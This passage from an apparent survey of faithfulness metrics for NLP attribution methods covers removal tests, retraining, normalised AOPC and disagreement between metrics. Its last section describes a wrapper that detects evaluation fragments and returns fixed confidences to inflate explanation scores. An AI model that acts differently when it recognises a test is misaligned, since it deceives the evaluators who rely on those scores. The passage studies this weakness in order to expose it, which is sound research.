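If unfamiliarity is the problem, some replacement rules should be worse than others. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- setting the model's attention to the removed tokens to zero, so that nothing else in the network can draw on them;
- replacing each token with the mask token;
- deleting the tokens, which shortens the text;
- replacing each token's embedding with zeros;
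- marginalising, which averages the predictions over likely substitute words, as Marg does.

They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models with different random seeds on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Since every removal rule was applied to the same tokens, they attributed any difference in accuracy to how strange the rule made the text.

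Attention masking and the mask token did best. For BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.61 percentage points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. For RoBERTa, the margins reached 5.48 points on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2. Zero embeddings did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Marginalising regularly trailed the best rule by more than 10 points.

Accuracy is a reasonable proxy for familiarity when comparing a mask with a row of zeros, since neither has any meaning. It is less convincing for marginalising, which fills the gaps with real words. If the fillings for "The acting is ___" include "terrible", the classifier may get the label wrong because the added word is misleading evidence, even though the sentence looks normal.

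Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) found nearly the opposite ranking in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, using Gemma-2b, a newer type of model that predicts the next token. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if its surprisal under the model was higher than that of 99% of the original SST-2 sentences. They tested a version of the model with extra training on the classification task and the general instruction-following version. They used each of three attribution methods to choose which tokens to remove, and the ranges below cover all three.

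| What replaces the tokens | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned Gemma (%) | Out-of-distribution, instruction-tuned Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Words written by an editor model | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Attention set to zero | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

For the instruction-tuned model, the two rules that Hase and colleagues recommend are among the worst. A recommendation based on BERT, which was trained to fill in masks, apparently doesn't carry over to a model without that training. In the deletion row, the share of texts that became out-of-distribution also depends on which method chose the tokens. It was 19.9% for a gradient method and 81.4% for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. A benchmark that compared those two methods by deletion would test KernelSHAP on far more out-of-distribution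 texts than the gradient method.

The figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. The limit is set so that about 1% of unaltered sentences fall outside it, yet for two of the three methods, none of the masked sentences did. Masked sentences seem unlikely to be more normal than real ones, so low surprise is at best a rough sign of familiarity.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose to score attribution methods with an editor instead, a second language model they trained to fill gaps so that the text matches a requested label. They mask the 10% of tokens that a method ranks highest, have the editor fill the gaps to match the classifier's second-choice label, and check whether the prediction flips. If it doesn't, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. A method scores well if few tokens have to change. On SST-2 with the fine-tuned model, one gradient method required changing 33.5%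 of the tokens, compared with 44.6% for random choice and 45.7% for integrated gradients.

The altered texts are fluent, but the score now depends on the editor's skill and on what words fit the gaps. In "I really liked it", an editor given the position of "really" can write "never" and flip the prediction, even if "really" had almost no influence on the original prediction. The test finds positions where new wording could reverse the prediction, which may not be the positions of the words that produced it.

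### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues address this problem by training models on the altered inputs. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), computes an attribution for every training and test input and replaces the highest-ranked share of each input with a fixed filler. It then trains a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, they credit the attribution method with finding something important. ROAR requires repeating this process for every attribution method and every share removed. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

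Redundancy in text is a problem for ROAR. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", an attribution method might correctly identify "great" as a word the model relied on. When ROAR masks "great" and retrains the model, the new model learns the label from "liked" and loses no accuracy, so the attribution method looks worthless. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore made the procedure recursive. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, recompute the attributions on the new model, mask the next 10%, and so on. The second round can find "liked", because the new model depends on it.

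They summarise the result as a relative area between curves (RACU). Let $b(x)$ be the model's performance after masking a random share $x$ of the tokens, and $p(x)$ its performance after masking the share that the attribution method ranks highest. Then, approximating the integrals from the 10% steps,

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 [b(x) - p(x)]\,dx}{\int_0^1 [b(x) - b(1)]\,dx}.$$

A method no better than chance scores 0, and one that immediately brought performance down to the fully masked level would score 100%. No method was consistently best across eight datasets. Integrated gradients scored 56.7% on SNLI with RoBERTa but −13.9% on the same data with an older recurrent network.

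Retraining introduces its own error because the masking can leak the correct label. The attributions explain that label, so they pick out "bad" in negative reviews and the procedure masks it, but "bad" stays visible in a positive review that says "not bad". The new model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. When Madsen, Meade and colleagues ran RoBERTa on one of their question-answering datasets, performance rose slightly at 60% masking, and they think this leakage explains the rise. They argue that leakage can make a method look worse than it is but never better.

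The more basic objection is that the retrained model is no longer the model to be explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small counterexample. Each input consists of two random bits, and the label equals the first. An attribution method marks the bit that the model treats as important, which is sometimes the second. If the method instead always marks the first bit, its marks contain no information about the model. But ROAR then removes the source of the label every time, so accuracy falls to chance and the method's score improves. By the same logic, a list of sentiment words compiled without running any model could score well under ROAR on film reviews.

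Song and colleagues found the effect in practice on images. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Even the random baseline depends on the shape of the removed region. When half of each bird photograph was removed, retrained accuracy was 71% for scattered random pixels and 28% for a random rectangle. Blur has no exact counterpart in text, and these numbers shouldn't be carried over to it. The two-bit counterexample, however, applies to any data.

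Madsen, Meade and colleagues accept the main consequence, that their procedure can evaluate a type of model on a task but not a particular trained model. This is a major limitation for someone who has to explain one decision by one deployed system.

### Training on incomplete text from the start

The alternative is to train the model on altered inputs before anyone uses or explains it, so that the same model is both scored and used. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training example, with the same label, that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This doubles the number of training examples and lowers test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. But accuracy on texts with missing tokens rises by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement rules almost disappear.

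The new training also changes the scores a great deal. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness that a random search could find fell from 55.78 to 31.62 points. On SNLI, Anchors, a method that looks for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, had a better sufficiency score than LIME with ordinary training (11.9 against 20.0, lower being better) but a worse one with the new training (31.0 against 27.1). Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to get on unfamiliar inputs, where the model's confidence is easily pushed to 0 or 1.

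That may be right, but the experiment also changed the model. A classifier trained on fragments has to work from whichever words are left, so it may learn to spread its reliance over more of the text. Removing a few words would then matter less, and comprehensiveness would fall for a reason unrelated to how unfamiliar the inputs are. The results don't separate these two effects.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, made the training more flexible. They left half of each batch intact and removed a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, from each text in the other half. On 16 datasets they found no loss of ordinary accuracy, though some models needed about twice as many passes through the data and a few runs on artificial tasks failed to converge.

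They also checked whether the masked texts had become familiar to the model, which earlier work had assumed. Training uses random masks, but a removal test masks the words that an attribution method selects, and a model familiar with random masks may not be familiar with these. So they recorded the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts and tested whether the values on selectively masked texts fitted the same distribution. The values consistently fitted after the new training, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking, but often didn't after ordinary training. This doesn't prove that the new training made the texts familiar, because a statistical test like this can only reject familiarity.

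With this training, methods that work by masking scored highest. On SST-2, leave-one-out reached a RACU of 171% and a search that directly optimises the masking order reached 187%, compared with 40% for a plain gradient. Values above 100% are possible because these methods can push the model towards the opposite label. Training on masked inputs does not weaken Ju and colleagues' argument that a removal test favours methods resembling itself. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also claim that their training makes the explanations themselves more faithful. They did not compare it directly with ordinary training because, by their own argument, the score would be invalid there.

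### Refusals and stored knowledge

Large language models complicate this further, because most people who want explanations of them can't retrain them, and a prompt with pieces missing can trigger behaviour that a classifier doesn't have. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on explanations that models write about themselves, collects several such problems from earlier studies. The tests it criticises include those that remove the words a model names as important, which work like removal tests for token attributions.

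Two confounds can distort a removal score in opposite directions. A model may refuse to answer an unnatural-looking prompt, in which case the probability of the original answer drops sharply and comprehensiveness is high, whichever words were removed. It may also ignore the task input and answer from knowledge stored in its weights, or keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed. The probability then hardly changes, and comprehensiveness is close to zero.

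Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that an explanation can be judged wrong if the prediction survives without the words that supposedly caused it, but this doesn't follow in general. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and includes a passage saying that it is Paris. The model may well have taken the answer from the passage, yet without the passage it can still give the same answer from what it learned in training. A better test would change the passage to name another city. If the answer changed with it, the passage was having an effect, although a model that kept answering "Paris" might have processed the passage without following it.

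Some of the variation is unrelated to the removed content. Deleting a comma can change a model's output, and the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. A removal score for a language model therefore needs repeated runs and a comparison with edits that shouldn't matter, such as a change of spacing, to show how much of the variation is ordinary instability.

More natural edits avoid some of these problems. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to rewrite the input, on the grounds that the result is more realistic than deleting words or replacing them at random. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that machine-written edits may contain hidden patterns, and they cite evidence that models favour their own text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh didn't test the end-of-sequence tokens that Walker and Ewetz used as filler, but their results for masks and unknown-word tokens are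 a reason to measure how that filler affects an instruction-tuned model before trusting the scores.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a small network as a substitute for language models available only through a paid interface. The network scores how well a response fits a prompt, and they use it to find the prompt sentences that influenced a given part of the response. Masked prompts are unfamiliar to the small network too, so their procedure can send shortened prompts to the real model at intervals and update the network on the replies. This adapts the network to incomplete prompts but leaves the language model unchanged. If the language model answers a shortened prompt from memory, the network is trained on that answer too.

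### Counting only the perturbations that training supports

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, proposes two conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement requires that the attribution predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change under a stated family of perturbations. Validity requires that the model was trained on those perturbations or explicitly prepared for them. Under this definition, a high comprehensiveness score obtained by masking words isn't evidence of faithfulness for an ordinary next-token model, because the model was neither trained on masked words nor prepared for them.

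Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from Guide Labs, is trained on masked inputs by design. It learns to write by restoring texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been masked. A mask is therefore an ordinary input that means "no information here". Guide Labs reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This gap can't be attributed to masking alone, because Steerling-8B also contains a layer of labelled concepts and differs from the other models in many other ways.

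How strictly to apply the condition to existing models is an open question. Web text includes typing errors and censored documents, so chat models have been trained on some text with missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar mention the easy option of telling the model in the prompt that some content may be redacted and marked as such. An experimenter can measure whether this makes a redacted prompt familiar enough, for instance with the surprise test that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used.

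Even when masked inputs are valid, the original problem with removal tests remains: removing a word may not show how much it contributed when it was present. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues define an input attribution that is a leave-one-out score, with a mask replacing the omitted token. For single tokens, it agrees with the perturbation by definition, but it may not when several tokens are masked together. A model trained to restore masked words is also good at guessing them. If "great" is masked to give "The acting is [mask]. I loved every minute", the model can infer that the missing word is favourable, so its confidence in "positive" may barely fall. That response is learned, stable and familiar, but it doesn't reveal how much "great" contributed to the original prediction.

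## Why scores mislead when read alone or compared across models

A removal score can give a wrong impression of an explanation even when the model has seen plenty of incomplete text in training and the replacement rule suits the question, so that the altered inputs are acceptable. The score also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how it combines them. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this dependence with models small enough for readers to calculate the scores by hand.

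### Two correct explanations with different scores

The first two models add up four inputs, each of which is 1 if a token is present and 0 if it is missing:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

With all four tokens present, both models output 1, and each token contributes its weight. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and integrated gradients gave different results for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, but here, with zeros for missing tokens, all three return the weights.

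Edin and colleagues use the version of AOPC that removes one token at a time until none is left and averages the falls over all the removals. For comprehensiveness the most important token goes first. For sufficiency the least important goes first, and a low average is good because losing unimportant tokens should cost little. The total falls after each removal are:

| Tokens removed | $f_1$, most important first | $f_1$, least important first | $f_2$, most important first | $f_2$, least important first |
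|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.50** | **0.90** | **0.35** |

Both attributions are exactly right, but the one for $f_2$ scores better on comprehensiveness (0.90 against 0.75) and sufficiency (0.35 against 0.50). The scores differ only because $f_2$ gets most of its output from one token, while $f_1$ spreads its reliance over several. No explanation of $f_1$ could score higher than 0.75 on comprehensiveness. The sufficiency scores add no independent evidence, because the two metrics always sum to 1.25 in an additive model with four tokens and a total fall of 1.

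The top token accounts for 70% of $f_2$'s output but only 40% of $f_1$'s, so $f_2$ is easier to summarise in a short highlight. The 0.90 could be read as reflecting this advantage, which may be a good reason to choose $f_2$. But the advantage is a property of the model, and Edin and colleagues suggest measuring it separately, by the entropy of the attribution (how evenly the importance is spread).

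### Redundant and interacting words

The other two models combine tokens in pairs:

$$f_3(x) = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$f_4(x) = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

In the OR model, $f_3$, either token of a pair is enough, much as "great" or "superb" alone can support a positive label. In the AND model, $f_4$, both tokens must be present, as in "not bad". The correct attribution for these models is disputed, so Edin and colleagues tried removing the tokens in every order and recorded the lowest and highest AOPC.

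The highest-scoring order for the OR model removes $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ in turn. The first removal changes nothing because $x_2$ is still there, so the falls are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, with an average of 0.60. In the AND model, removing $x_1$ breaks one pair and then removing $x_3$ breaks the other, so the falls are 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, with an average of 0.925.

The table adds the score of a random baseline, averaged over all 24 possible orders.

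| Model | Lowest AOPC | Random order, on average | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (additive, spread out) | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ (additive, concentrated) | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$ (OR) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$ (AND) | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ordering for the AND model has higher comprehensiveness than the best possible ordering for the OR model. A random ordering for the AND model also scores higher than the correct explanation of $f_1$.

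Subtracting the random baseline doesn't make the models comparable, because the correct explanation of $f_1$ beats chance by 0.125 and that of $f_2$ beats it by 0.275.

### The same problem in language models

Edin and colleagues then tested twelve public language models built on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), RoBERTa and GPT-2. Each was trained on one of five datasets: Yelp business reviews, IMDb film reviews, SST-2 film reviews, AG-News articles or SNLI sentence pairs. They searched exhaustively for the highest attainable AOPC on each of 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 tokens. It averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An explanation that scored 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

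Those two models differ in both architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference changed the limit. Edin and colleagues also recommend correcting for the limits when two models differ only in their random seed. That seems sensible, but no two of their twelve models share both an architecture and a training set, so they didn't test it.

Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare AOPC scores across models. Five of these propose training strategies meant to make models more interpretable. If such training teaches a model to rely on fewer words, comprehensiveness can rise even though the explanation method is no more accurate than before. The eleven also include Hase and colleagues' comparison of ordinary models with models trained on incomplete text. The BoolQ score that fell sharply in that comparison was the best a search could find, so it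 was an estimate of the upper limit. Edin and colleagues didn't rerun the eleven studies, and it remains unclear how many of their conclusions would change.

### Rescaling to the attainable range

The correction that Edin and colleagues propose places each score between the lowest and highest AOPC attainable for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

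The paper's algorithm uses this calculation. The equation in the paper's text instead subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0. With the algorithm's version, the correct explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ both get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* uses an older correction that divides by the effect of a blank input. This correction wouldn't help with the toy models, because that effect is 1 for all four.

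Edin and colleagues tested how much normalisation matters in practice by comparing rankings before and after it, using eight attribution methods. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
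|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The order of the models usually changed more than the order of the methods within a model. Edin and colleagues call this pattern consistent across datasets, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception, and for comprehensiveness on SST-2 the two orders changed by almost the same amount. The SNLI and AG-News values for models are also coarse, because only three of the twelve models were trained on each dataset.

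For a single model and a single input, normalisation can't change the order of the methods, because it only shifts and rescales the scores. It can change their order on average over many inputs, because each input has its own lowest and highest possible scores. Suppose one review allows scores from 0 to 0.9 and another from 0 to 0.1. Method A scores 0.60 and 0.02 on them, and method B scores 0.50 and 0.09. Before normalisation, A has the higher average, 0.31 against 0.295. Afterwards, B leads by 0.73 to 0.43, because the second review now counts as much as the first. That equal weighting is debatable, since the order of removal hardly affects the model's output on the second review.

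### What normalisation leaves unsolved

Finding the limits takes much more computation than ordinary AOPC, which runs the model once per token. The search covers every possible ordering of the tokens, and 12 tokens have 479 million orderings. The model would only have to run on the 4,096 different subsets of those tokens, but that number doubles with every extra token. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the ordering one token at a time and keeps only the $B$ most promising partial orderings at each step. This takes about $BN^2$ runs for a text of $N$ tokens. With $B = 5$, a text of 100 tokens took around a minute on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took around ten minutes.

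A narrow beam can miss the true limit. In the OR model, every first removal leaves the output unchanged, so a search that keeps one partial ordering might remove $x_3$ first. It would then remove $x_4$, the only token whose removal now changes the output, and end with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. Edin and colleagues suspect that such interactions explain why the AG-News models needed a beam of 1,000 when 5 was enough for the other datasets. A beam of 1,000 requires more than a million model runs for a typical AG-News text of 37 words.

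The limits also depend on how tokens are replaced, because the search uses the same replacement rule as the score. Edin and colleagues replaced tokens with the mask token, except in GPT-2, which has no mask token, so they used the end-of-sequence token there. On SNLI, GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar, as if it hardly mattered whether important or unimportant words were replaced first. They suspect that an end-of-sequence token in the middle of a sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces. Rescaling the scores doesn't remove this disruption. For images, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on what fills in the missing pixels.

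Chance scores still differ between models after normalisation. A random ordering averages 0.5 for the two additive models, 0.33 for the OR model and 0.67 for the AND model. A normalised comprehensiveness of 0.6 is therefore well above chance for the OR model and below it for the AND model. Papers that report normalised scores still need a random baseline for each model.

Normalised scores can still differ between models. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through the network's layers, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. Both models were trained on IMDb. Edin and colleagues hypothesise that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' simplifying assumptions less well, such as the assumption that tokens contribute independently, but they didn't examine the model's internal workings to check.

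### Metrics that share a name

Even for one model, the best explanation may depend on the metric. In the OR model, no explanation is best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The orderings with the highest comprehensiveness, 0.60, have a sufficiency of 0.40, while the best attainable is 0.325. The orderings that attain 0.325 have a comprehensiveness of at most 0.425.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives a sharper example, in which a model outputs 20 when four tokens are present. Removing the tokens one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The infidelity calculation here resets a single token at random, and the other two scores use the two highest-ranked tokens.

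| Attribution | Infidelity ↓ | Sufficiency ↓ | Comprehensiveness ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single token, but it comes last on both of the other scores. This is because tokens 1 and 2 produce an output of only 1 without the other two tokens.

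Similar reversals occur with trained models. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) ranked four explanations of a sentiment model's prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME came last on sufficiency but first on the share of tokens that must be deleted, in order of importance, before the predicted label changes. Leave-one-out came first on sufficiency and last on the other metric.

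Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity to decide which metrics to trust. They paired explanations from real methods with random ones for the same input and counted how often a metric gave the real one the better score. Comprehensiveness favored the real explanation in about 76% of pairs and sufficiency in about 74%, averaged over three datasets, for both a BERT model and a simpler convolutional network. They recommend these two metrics, which are also fairly quick to compute.

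The lowest result was 8% to 10%, for a metric that checks only whether deleting the top token changes the label. Deleting one token rarely does, so most pairs tied. Because a tie counts against the metric, the low result doesn't mean that random explanations usually won. The other percentages are also hard to interpret, because Chan and colleagues assume that a real method's explanation is very likely to be more faithful than a random one. If it sometimes isn't, then comprehensiveness was right about some of the 24% of pairs that count against it.

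The recommendation did poorly in a later test. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* measured diagnosticity on four text datasets with five attribution methods and obtained 39% for normalised comprehensiveness and 35% for normalised sufficiency. The soft versions reached 53% and 46%. A metric that ignored the explanation would score near 50% if there were no ties. It is hard to say what caused the drop, because the normalised formulas set negative falls to zero, which may have produced ties, and the datasets and methods were partly different from the earlier ones. The ranking of methods also depended on the metric. DeepLIFT's explanations beat random ones more often than any other method's under soft comprehensiveness, but ranked fourth of five under the ordinary version.

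Studies of other data also find disagreement, though it is sometimes narrower than their titles suggest. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on five datasets of tabular data, such as loan applications. The first perturbs the top $k$ features and measures the change in prediction. The second perturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. The third, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes that other methods produce. Barr and colleagues report little consensus among the three, but the two perturbation metrics ranked the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on all five datasets. The disagreement about the top explanations came from bottleneck distance, which measures similarity to other explanations and, as Barr and colleagues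 acknowledge, has no built-in standard for a good explanation.

Their controlled test is more worrying. They shuffled a growing share of a linear model's exact explanations among the inputs, making the set steadily less faithful. Only the metric based on the model's performance worsened steadily. The top-$k$ metric did not, and its rankings also depended on $k$. On a spam dataset with 57 features, one version of integrated gradients ranked first up to $k = 11$, another from 12 to 41, and a third after that. With one type of noise, a random explanation outranked a real one.

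In image recognition, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) finds that metrics with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods similarly, while metrics designed to fix their weaknesses produce notably different rankings. Agreement between two deletion tests is therefore only weak evidence that a ranking is right. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations that language models wrote for their answers to commonsense questions. The two metrics disagreed on about 48% of the explanations, averaged over four models.

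Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing how to measure faithfulness. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) counts nine metrics under the heading of faithfulness in Quantus, a widely used software toolkit. Sarpong and Commey advise using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. That makes selective reporting harder, but averaging the results would not produce a better measure of faithfulness if the metrics test different claims.

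### Reading a published result

DeYoung and colleagues reported a comprehensiveness score of 0.187 for LIME on film reviews. Without knowing the range of attainable scores, a reader cannot tell whether that is close to the best possible or far from it.

LIME's lead of 0.129 over the random baseline is evidence that its ranking contains information about how this model responds to deletion. It doesn't show that any particular explanation is good, because a method can beat the random baseline on average and still do worse than it on many individual reviews. The random baseline is also easy to beat. The fixed list of sentiment words that could do well under ROAR would probably beat it, so that list would be a stricter baseline.

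The results support ranking LIME first for this model and dataset when words are removed by deletion, though it led attention weights by only 0.004 on sufficiency. Gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, so second place depends on whether the reader wants to know which words are necessary for the model's prediction or which are sufficient for it.

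## How explanation benchmarks can be gamed

Researchers can misread a removal score even when they use it in good faith. Once papers compete on the score, researchers also have a reason to raise it, and some ways of raising it don't improve the explanation. This is gaming, an instance of Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original version, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its more familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

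*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks, which are valid only while their scores correlate with the ability they are meant to measure. If a model has only memorised the questions in a maths benchmark, testing it on new questions will reveal this. Explanation scores have no equivalent check, because nobody has the model's true reasoning to compare the explanations with. A score could therefore stop correlating with faithfulness without anyone noticing.

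### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues set out to show how far someone could push comprehensiveness and sufficiency while changing almost nothing that a user would see. Their method exploits a property of the two formulas. In ERASER's convention a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so a natural combined score is the first minus the second:

$$\bigl[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j\bigr] - \bigl[m(x)_j - m(r)_j\bigr] = m(r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j.$$

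The model's confidence on the original text, $m(x)_j$, cancels out of the combined score. The original text still determines the predicted class $j$ and the highlights $r$, but the score uses only the model's confidence on two fragments. Ordinary users never submit those fragments, so the model's outputs on them can be arbitrary without affecting anyone but the evaluator.

The first of the wrapper's two parts is a detector, a separate BERT classifier that identifies the type of input. When the classes are positive and negative, there are five types: a whole text, the highlights from a text the model classified as positive, the highlights from one it classified as negative, and the remainder of each after the highlights are removed. Training examples are easy to make. Hsia and colleagues run the model and the explanation method on the training set, split each text into highlights and remainder,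 and label the pieces. They have to repeat this for every combination of model and explanation method.

The second part sets the confidence. If the detector classifies the input as a whole text, the wrapper returns the original model's answer. For highlights from a positive text, it returns a confidence of 1 in "positive", and for the remainder of a positive text, it returns 0.

In the film review from the first section, the original model's confidence in "positive" was 0.7 on the whole text, 0.8 on the highlights and 0.4 on the remainder. With the wrapper, the whole review still gets 0.7 and the highlights are the same, but the two fragments now get 1.0 and 0.0:

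$$\text{comprehensiveness} = 0.7 - 0.0 = 0.7 \quad (\text{before: } 0.3)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = 0.7 - 1.0 = -0.3 \quad (\text{before: } -0.1)$$

Both scores are now at their limits, and the combined score rises from 0.4 to its maximum of 1.

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on the ERASER datasets, using the top 10% of tokens as highlights. The table shows their results for film reviews (Movies) and BoolQ, with sufficiency converted to ERASER's sign convention, where lower is better.

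| Dataset and source of highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Movies, integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Movies, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
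| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

The models' F1 scores, a measure of how well they classify, stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. Comprehensiveness rose a great deal in every row. Sufficiency improved clearly only on BoolQ, and on Movies with integrated gradients it got slightly worse. The Movies model's confidence on whole reviews averaged about 0.99, so even a perfect wrapper could only have lowered sufficiency to about −0.01. The detector was right about 91% to 94% of the time on Movies, and its mistakes probably explain the remaining shortfall.

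The wrapper also raises the scores of worthless explanations. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.10 with the original model and 0.75 with the wrapped one. LIME, the best real method on the original model, had 0.31, so a reader who saw only the scores would prefer the random highlights. MultiRC provides the best evidence because the paper prints identical random-baseline rows for the other two datasets, Movies and BoolQ, and at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

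Wrapping the model can change its predictions slightly. F1 on MultiRC fell by up to 1.1 points when the detector mistook whole texts for fragments. Explanations based on attention weights don't change, because the weights come from a run on the whole text. LIME's highlights could change if it were run on the wrapped model, because LIME builds its explanation from the model's answers to incomplete copies of the text, and the detector might react to those copies.

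One defense of the metric is that the wrapped model is a different model, and its comprehensiveness score is correct because it does lose all its confidence when the highlighted words are removed. If an evaluator fixes one model and compares several explanation methods on it, nobody can add a wrapper. But ERASER is a benchmark for models that supply rationales with their predictions, so participants submit both the model and the explanations. This kind of gaming can also be unintentional. Training that rewards comprehensiveness could produce a network that loses its confidence on any incomplete sentence, because that is an easy way to increase the reward.

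Training the model on incomplete text, the remedy for out-of-distribution inputs, would not stop the wrapper, because its detector can still recognise fragments after the model has been trained on them. Realistic replacements for the removed words might stop it, since Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may fail when the altered inputs look like ordinary text.

### Explanations that encode the answer

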